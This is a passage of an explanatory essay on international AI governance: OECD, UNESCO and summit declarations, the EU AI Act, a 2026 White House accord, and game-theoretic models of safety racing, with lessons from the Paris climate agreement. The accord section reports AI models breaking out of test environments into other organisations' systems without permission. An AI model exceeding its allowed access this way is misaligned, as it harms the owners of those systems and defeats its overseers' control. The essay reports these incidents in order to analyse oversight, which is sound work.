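# Global norms for AI and the race to the bottom: lessons from climate agreements and pandemic data-sharing

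## What international AI norms exist and whom they bind

International norms for artificial intelligence are shared expectations about how governments and companies should build, test and use AI systems. Governments began writing them down together in 2019, when the main concerns were privacy and discrimination. Since 2023 attention has moved towards frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build, mainly in the United States and China. By early December 2026, efforts to set norms included principles that almost every state had endorsed, a European law with fines, a new organisation in Shanghai, and promises that six American companies made at the White House. Nearly all the written norms are voluntary.

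The governments and companies that make these promises are also rivals. Testing a model takes weeks and money, and a competitor may use those weeks to get ahead. Much of the dispute over AI governance is about whether they will keep their promises under that pressure.

### Norms, law and races

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not the law requires it. Queuing is an everyday example. Nobody fines people for pushing in, but others object, and most people wait their turn. Soft law is a norm in written form, such as a declaration or a set of principles, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. Binding law creates legal duties. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept its duties after signing, and a statute binds the people and companies under one government's authority.

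Voluntary commitments can be at least as strong as binding law in practice. A state that breaks a treaty often faces no court or fine, and the other parties can only protest, retaliate or leave. A company that breaks a voluntary promise can lose customers or government contracts, and legislators can later turn the promise into a statute.

A race to the bottom is a process in which rivals lower their standards because each fears losing ground to those with lower ones. Suppose several haulage firms serve one route and all give their drivers eight hours' rest a night. One firm cuts the rest to six hours and delivers sooner, at a lower price. Its rivals would rather keep the longer rest, but they are losing customers, so they cut to six as well. Then one firm cuts to five. In the end every driver is tired and the road is more dangerous, but no firm has an advantage because they all made the same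 cuts.

Free riding often goes with such a race. A free rider benefits from others' restraint without exercising any itself, as the first firm did when its tired drivers used a road that everyone else's rested drivers kept fairly safe. Similarly, an AI developer that skips safety tests can profit from the public trust that its more careful competitors have earned. In September 2026, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

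The term frontier AI is harder to define. In 2023 the British government defined it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks", as quoted in Context's *Britain's AI Summit*. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so a promise about frontier models covers different systems each year and may no longer cover last year's models while people still use them.

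### Principles and summit declarations

The oldest international AI norms are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly rich democracies. Forty-two countries, including the United States but not China, adopted them in May 2019. They agreed to promote AI systems that respect human rights, work safely, are transparent enough for people to challenge their results, and have someone accountable for them. A government that neglects the principles faces no penalty beyond an unfavorable comparison with its peers.

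China endorsed AI principles through the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that also includes Russia. In 2019 the G20 adopted its own non-binding AI Principles, which its members drew from the OECD's. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their treatment of AI governance. Turobov takes this as a sign that states can keep cooperation on AI separate from their other disputes. But the documents are weak evidence of how states behave, because diplomats negotiate such texts line by line and would be quick to remove any talk of rivalry.

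All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. China was among them, but the United States was not a member at the time. Members agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that they would report periodically on what they had done to implement the Recommendation. UNESCO has no power to punish states that do not comply.

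Governments took up frontier AI at a series of summits, the first of which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there on the technology's risks, with both the United States and China among the signatories. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that China stayed away from the second day, which Britain kept for countries "with shared values", and that binding rules were never among the summit's aims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed at the summit to give governments deeper access to their models for testing before release. Critics outside the summit objected to its format. Context reported that Clara Maguire of The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, rejected the idea that large technology companies should have a forum to report to world leaders on their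 own voluntary commitments.

Three more summits followed:

- In Seoul, in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They would name in advance the risks that they would treat as intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. One of the sixteen, Zhipu AI, was Chinese.
- In Paris, in February 2025, about sixty countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, and the United States and Britain refused.
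- In New Delhi, in February 2026, more than eighty countries and organisations, the United States and China among them, endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with spreading access to AI.

No summit text carries a penalty, and no body has the job of checking whether the signatories have done what they promised.

### Texts with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States, Israel, the EU and several smaller European states signed on the first day, but a state must also ratify the treaty before its duties apply. Parties must make sure that AI systems used by public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more latitude in how they deal with private companies, and they may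 exempt national security work entirely. The treaty sets no fines and has no court of its own. All parties report to a regular conference of members, and if one party thinks another has broken the treaty, the two negotiate.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies to any company that sells AI systems or models in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* contrasts it with the American approach, noting that the Act has binding rules for high-risk systems and requires developers of the most powerful models to test for safety and report incidents in which a system causes harm or seriously breaches its limits. A company that sells a general-purpose model in breach of the Act risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The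 Act takes effect in stages, and the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in early December 2026.

### The Shanghai organisation and the twenty-country call

China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a ceremony Guterres attended. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds ten African and twelve Asian states. No Western power joined. The members' stated aims, as reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, are to promote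 cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account includes no limits on what developers may build and no penalties for members that fall short. The agreement creates an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and any rules for AI models would have to come later.

Two months later, on 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on keeping AI under human direction, oversight and control, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, endorsed it, along with leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries. These countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan also signed and had already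 joined the Shanghai organisation, so the two groups overlap.

The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification (outside checks that parties keep their promises) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. None of these requests is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories left the thresholds undefined and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most, since their companies build most of the models in question.

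### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the twenty-country call, President Donald Trump and senior figures from six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the two-page document.

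Each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models:

1. Staff monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They look in particular at cyber, biological and chemical threats, and at models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes the same check independently.
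4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of all these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the concern with hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

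On 3 December, officials met the companies and the White House issued a statement with deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committees is less firm, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports from the same statement.

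A company that misses one of these dates breaks no law. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. For now, each company picks its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. The government has little capacity to do its own checks. Its AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An order that Trump signed in June lets companies show the government their strongest models up to thirty days before release, but TAG24 notes that this is also voluntary.

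### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain, absent from the September call, proposed its own plan on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction. He asked for international agreement on four "guardrails", set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have reason to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

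Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) dates the leaders' summit to 27–28 November 2027, so a signed text is probably a year away. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is to publish draft international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

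Choosing the G20 as the venue includes both the United States and China, but either can block an agreement because the group works by consensus. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. He signed the White House Accord the same month, so he seems to object more to outside control than to safety measures. He might accept a compact of voluntary promises, but he would be less likely to accept one with inspectors.

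### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who signed | What they undertook | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | 42 countries at adoption, including the US | Safe, accountable AI that respects rights | No penalty; peer comparison |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states, including China | Ethical limits on use; periodic reports | No penalty |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | From 28 countries and the EU (Bletchley) to more than 80 signatories (New Delhi) | Cooperation on risks and, later, on access | No penalty |
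| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Published safety frameworks and risk limits | No penalty |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, UK, US and others; binding after ratification | Protection of human rights and democracy | Negotiation between states |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU law; covers any company selling in the EU | Testing, transparency, incident reports | Fines |
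| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 countries, including China and Russia | Cooperation through a Shanghai body | No reported penalty |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Support for testing, shared incident reports and a possible new institution | No penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six US companies and President Trump | Four layers of controls and audits | No legal penalty |
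| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | Nobody yet | Four guardrails | Not yet settled |

Under these texts, only the EU can fine a developer, and only over business in Europe. The United States and China have endorsed some of the same declarations, but neither would face consequences for breaking them. Compliance with the other norms depends on whether governments and companies keep their word while competing with each other, which raises three questions. Does competition weaken voluntary norms? What can climate agreements and pandemic rules, which also involve rival states making sacrifices for a common benefit, teach about upholding them? And will developers and states share data about their own failures, as the September call and the British proposal both recommend?

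## The argument that competition wears norms down

People who expect competition to destroy voluntary norms usually rely on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They argue that companies and governments can break a norm even when they know they would all be better off if everyone kept it, and that this can happen without anyone being reckless.

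### Cheating in a single round

Suppose two AI companies have each promised to spend two months testing every new model before release. Each can keep the promise, or quietly skip the tests and release early. Each outcome has a score for how much a company values it. If both test, each scores 3. If only one skips the tests, it takes the customers and scores 5, and the other scores 0. If both skip, neither gains an advantage and both run more risk, so each scores 1.

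| One company's score | Rival keeps the norm | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the norm | 3 | 0 |
| Company cheats | 5 | 1 |

When two AI companies promise to follow a testing norm, each can keep the promise or cheat. If the rival tests, a company earns 5 by cheating and 3 by testing. If the rival cheats, it earns 1 by cheating and 0 by testing. Each company does better by cheating whatever it expects of the other, so both cheat and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to cheat alone, here 5), R (the reward when both keep the norm, 3), P (the punishment when both cheat, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff for keeping the norm alone, 0). The result is the same for any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, and a promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change the payoffs.

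The same table underlies the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this case and rejects it. Advocates of racing hold that each side should build as fast as it can regardless of what the other does, which is the claim that T is greater than R and P is greater than S.

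One response to the argument is to change the scores in the table. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of them change the scores: a bigger shared gain from cooperating (higher R), a smaller loss for a company that holds back when others don't (higher S), less to gain from cheating (lower T) and a heavier shared loss when everyone cheats (lower P). The fifth is trust, which changes what each company expects the other to do. Trade penalties for cheating would also lower T.

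Customers may lower T without any government's help. If buyers can see which products are unsafe, they will pay less for them or go elsewhere, and the careless company also risks lawsuits and new regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this as a repeated race in which a team that skips precautions may, with some probability, be found out and lose all its business for that round. In the table, a company that cheats alone with a 40 per cent chance of exposure expects 60 per cent of 5, which is 3, the same as for keeping the norm. Above 40 per cent, a company that expects its rival to test will test too. But at 40 per cent the score for joint cheating falls only from 1 to 0.6, which still beats the 0 for keeping the norm alone, so a company that expects its rival to cheat will go on cheating. Customers end the race entirely only if they also move to the careful company, so that keeping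 the norm alone scores more than 0.

This assumes that buyers can tell how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues doubted that they can, because a customer can no more inspect a complex AI model than a passenger can inspect aviation software. They also pointed out that some harm falls on people who never bought the product. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, pedestrians were at risk as well as drivers. Customer pressure should therefore work fairly well against a coding assistant that deletes its users' files, but badly against a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

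Askell and colleagues described their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledged that being first may be worth less than companies think, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear. If so, the payoff for defecting while others cooperate (T) is barely above the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), and nobody has much reason to hurry.

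### Repeated play and slow detection

AI companies release models repeatedly, so a company that cheats today may be worse off later. Suppose each company keeps the norm until it notices the other cheating, then cheats from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next round, so that a point next round is worth δ points now and a point the round after is worth δ². Let k be the number of rounds a company can cheat before its rival notices and responds.

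A company that always keeps the norm earns R in every round. The total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A company that cheats earns T for k rounds and P in every round after that, and its total is

T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + δ^k·P/(1−δ).

The norm can hold if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) leaves R ≥ T(1−δ^k) + δ^k·P, and collecting the terms in δ^k gives

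δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each round before anyone notices, and the denominator is how far the cheat's score drops once the rival responds. With the scores above, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival responds in the very next round (k = 1), the norm can hold whenever δ is at least 0.5. If the response takes four rounds, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. If it takes eight rounds, δ must be at least about 0.92.

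For a company with δ = 0.8, keeping the norm for ever is worth 3/0.2 = 15 points. Cheating is worth only 9 if the rival responds at once, but about 16.8 if the rival takes four rounds to notice. Although the company is equally patient in both cases, slow detection gives it more rounds at the high score and delays the punishment, which it therefore discounts more.

δ measures both a company's patience and the chance that there will be another round. A company that sees a one-in-five chance, each round, of someone winning outright cannot have a δ above 0.8, however patient its managers are. This may be the most damaging point for frontier AI, because the belief that a decisive breakthrough is close makes future punishment less of a deterrent. A known last round is worse still. Nobody fears retaliation after it, so everyone cheats in it, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and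 so on back to the first. Askell and colleagues thought AI development might have no end point, only a perpetual contest to stay ahead, which would be better for norms.

Detection is slow in AI partly because companies have internal models that outsiders have not seen. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing chance of a disaster that ends all their profits. Each firm has a reason to keep level with safety research, which the paper calls "pacing", because the other will start racing if it does not. But when new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, a firm can accelerate unseen and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. At low levels of risk, pacing cannot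 last, however short the delay. At middling levels, it lasts only if the delay is below a critical length. At high levels, fear of the disaster is enough to sustain pacing whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would gain from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

The formula is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, it gives the condition under which a norm can hold, but even when that condition is met, both companies cheating from the start is just as stable, because a company that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too. Second, retaliation is hard to target when there are many firms. With two firms it hurts the offender, but with ten, a firm that drops its own safety tests to punish one cheat also hurts the eight others that kept their word, and they may then drop their tests too.

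### Trading safety for speed

Developers can cheat gradually, trimming their precautions step by step as the haulage firms did with their drivers' rest. The best-known model of this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams compete once to build a transformative AI system. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

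A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e to the team, so its expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

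The term μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners on safety. When skill decides most of the race, teams gain little from cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero with two teams, but only to 60 per cent with five.

At high enmity, teams in the model skimp on safety even though an unsafe system hurts its owner first. The winner of a disastrous race gets 0, the worst possible score, but coming second is nearly as bad. The risk to owners gives them a strong reason to be careful only if they think a disaster is much worse than losing, which in the model means low enmity (a low e).

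Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

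Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that whether it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects the race. In the earlier model, the team with the best score always wins. Theirs has two states race with some randomness in the result, and a race is more decisive when a small lead is more likely to settle it. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart relax, while states that find they are close cut safety. In highly decisive races the second effect is larger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In other races it is safer. Decisive races are also usually more dangerous, as are races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

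They illustrated the pattern with two Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, with hundreds by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4, against 40 American ones. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, information encouraged competition instead. The launch in October 1957 showed both governments how close they were, and the space race followed. Because these examples were picked to fit a theory, they show that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

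The results on information need not conflict with the detection formula, in which seeing more is always better, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. In the race models, states learn how strong a rival is, and they race only once, so nobody can reward restraint later. In the repeated game, companies learn whether a rival has kept its word, and can respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly note that information may play a different role where states can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour. A norm of publishing safety test results could therefore help, whereas a norm of publishing capability scores could intensify the race.

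More recent models keep the basic trade-off between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split scarce resources between the two. When the same resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines the state that is behind in a race. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Competition between two states therefore does not necessarily lead them to race at full speed.

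### Is the race a coordination game?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) applied the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they warned that if the United States and China each believe the first to build it could dominate the other, the two countries may race to the bottom on safety. They identified three dangers: a rival may build it first, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the technology. The third changes the countries' incentives, because such a disaster would harm everyone, including whoever caused it.

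If there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster whenever at least one company cheats, and a disaster gives each company a score of −20, the scores in the table change. Cheating alone is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5. The scores for the other outcomes that involve cheating change in the same way.

| One company's score, with shared disaster | Rival keeps the norm | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
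| Company keeps the norm | 3 | −2 |
| Company cheats | 2.5 | −1.1 |

If the rival keeps the norm, keeping it is now the better choice, with a payoff of 3 against 2.5. If the rival cheats, cheating is still better, at −1.1 against −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. It is a coordination problem, because each side does best by matching what the other does.

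*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when building alone becomes worse than nobody building. It assigns a value of W to winning, −D to catastrophe and zero to nobody building. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building alone is worth (1−p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W+D). That threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, which seriously weakens the argument that one side must race because it cannot bear the other side winning.

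In the detection formula, T is now smaller than R, so the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds for any δ and any delay. A company that is sure its rival will keep the norm therefore gains nothing by cheating, even if it is never caught. But with the scores in the second table, keeping the norm is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is at least 64 per cent likely to keep it too. Slow detection is still harmful because it leaves companies unsure whether their rivals are keeping the norm.

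In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examined this guessing directly. In their model, two firms develop a dangerous technology until they stop, and stopping is permanent. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees the other stop at once, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust matters too, because every outcome ends in ruin if the firms think it likely enough that the rival would never stop under any circumstances. Faster detection can also do harm. It makes waiting for the other firm to stop first more attractive, and at middling levels of trust this can destroy an arrangement under which both would have stopped immediately.

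The paper opens with a public exchange at Davos in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers match the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but they are weak evidence, because an executive who secretly hoped to be the only one still racing would have said the same thing.

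The best reply to the pessimists is that AI safety is a coordination game, but this depends on how high the risk of disaster is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. (In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its strategy alone.) At middling risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at all times. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing can last. In one of their examples with middling risk, a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

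Each player acts on the risk as it judges it. The most common mistake in applying the stag hunt to AI is to use one's own estimate of p, the chance of catastrophe, instead of each player's. A government or company that puts that chance at one in a thousand may still be in a prisoner's dilemma while its worried rival is in a stag hunt. The first will cheat, and the second, expecting this, does best to race as well, so the most optimistic player draws everyone into the race. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss its dangers as science fiction, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American fears of a determined rival would be partly self-fulfilling. Players also differ in how much they value winning. One reader of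 the LessWrong post objected that an ageing leader might see fast progress as a personal chance to escape death, and so value winning far more than a citizen would.

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposed a way around the disagreement in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman argued that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back, but that this does not require them to like or believe each other. The two sides could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow down or stop when those signs appear. Wagman conceded that perfect verification is impossible, and argued that the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalty heavy enough, that each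 side is better off keeping the agreement. Such an agreement could survive between two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, since the more optimistic one would keep it to avoid the penalty.

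## The case for a wide agreement built on national pledges

Advocates of a wide agreement would start by asking nearly every government to write its own pledge, whereas Wagman's proposal starts with two rivals, a list of warning signs and a penalty. The advocates' model is the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015 and that all but four countries now belong to.

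Supporters of a wide agreement accept that the first pledges will be weak. They expect a government to take on a modest duty sooner than a strict one, and to promise more once it sees others keeping their word. They argue that a weak treaty with everyone in it can be tightened later, and that a strict one protects nobody if the largest states refuse to join. Membership matters so much to them because every country benefits from one country's emission cuts, which lets countries free ride on the efforts of others. According to the magazine Resources, the main rationale for the climate treaties is to get all countries moving in the same direction, at different speeds.

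### From Kyoto to Paris

Governments first tried binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised states agreed to limit their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. Perlo (2025) writes in *After Paris* that American politicians saw that emission caps would handicap their economy while China could go on burning coal. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

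Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but they rose instead. The protocol required a state that missed its limit to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent as a penalty. In December 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The protocol allowed members to withdraw, and Canada's exit took effect a year later, before the penalty could apply.

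Climate negotiators concluded that states would stay in a treaty only if it let them choose their own targets. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (2025) credits the switch to self-chosen targets with bringing in more countries and easing the gridlock of earlier talks.

### The five-year cycle

Paris works by pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and all of them periodically examine progress together. The cycle has four steps:

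1. Each state files a target, called a nationally determined contribution. It can be of any size, and states count in different ways. Some promise a cut in total emissions and others a cut relative to the size of their economy.
2. Every two years the state reports its emissions and its progress in a common format, and experts from other countries review the report.
3. Every five years all the parties hold a global stocktake. They add up everyone's efforts and compare the sum with the shared goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. The first stocktake was in 2023 and the next is due in 2028.
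4. Two years after the stocktake each state files a new target, which should go further than its last one.

Under the Paris Agreement, a state must have a target but has no legal duty to meet it. If it fails to file a target or to report, an expert committee can only ask why and offer help. According to Harvard International Review, the agreement relies on reputation, and its supporters prefer this because it encourages "healthy competition", whereas punishment would breed antagonism. In repeated-game terms, the agreement makes it easier to notice a state that falls short and leaves retaliation to public opinion.

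### What happened to the warming projections

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with policies every year in its Emissions Gap Report. In the 2026 edition, as summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if every state meets its pledge and keeps up similar efforts afterwards. Projections at the time of the Paris Agreement were 3 to 3.5°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). Climate Action Tracker, an independent project of two research organisations, makes its own estimates. Its 2015 figure comes from Climate Action Tracker (2025) and its latest ones from LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* (2026).

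| Projected warming by 2100 | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| When states adopted Paris, 2015 | 3–3.5°C | 3.6°C |
| Current policies, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| All pledges for 2030 and 2035 met | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| All net-zero promises met as well | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

On these figures, projected warming has fallen by between 0.2 and 0.9°C in eleven years. The size of the drop depends heavily on the starting point, and some people choose a higher one. According to The Independent's *UN report* (2025), the world was heading for about 4°C of warming before the Paris Agreement.

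According to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances* (2026), Climate Action Tracker found that pledges took about a degree off its warming projections in the first five years and that progress stopped around 2020. Segye Ilbo's *1.5도 지킬 창 닫혔다”… 남은 건 '되돌리기' 싸움* (2026) reports that by 6 November 2026, 158 countries had submitted targets for 2035, covering about 90 per cent of world emissions. The projection for pledges did not move. UNEP calculates that emissions must fall 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, from 2025 levels, to keep peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C. The pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

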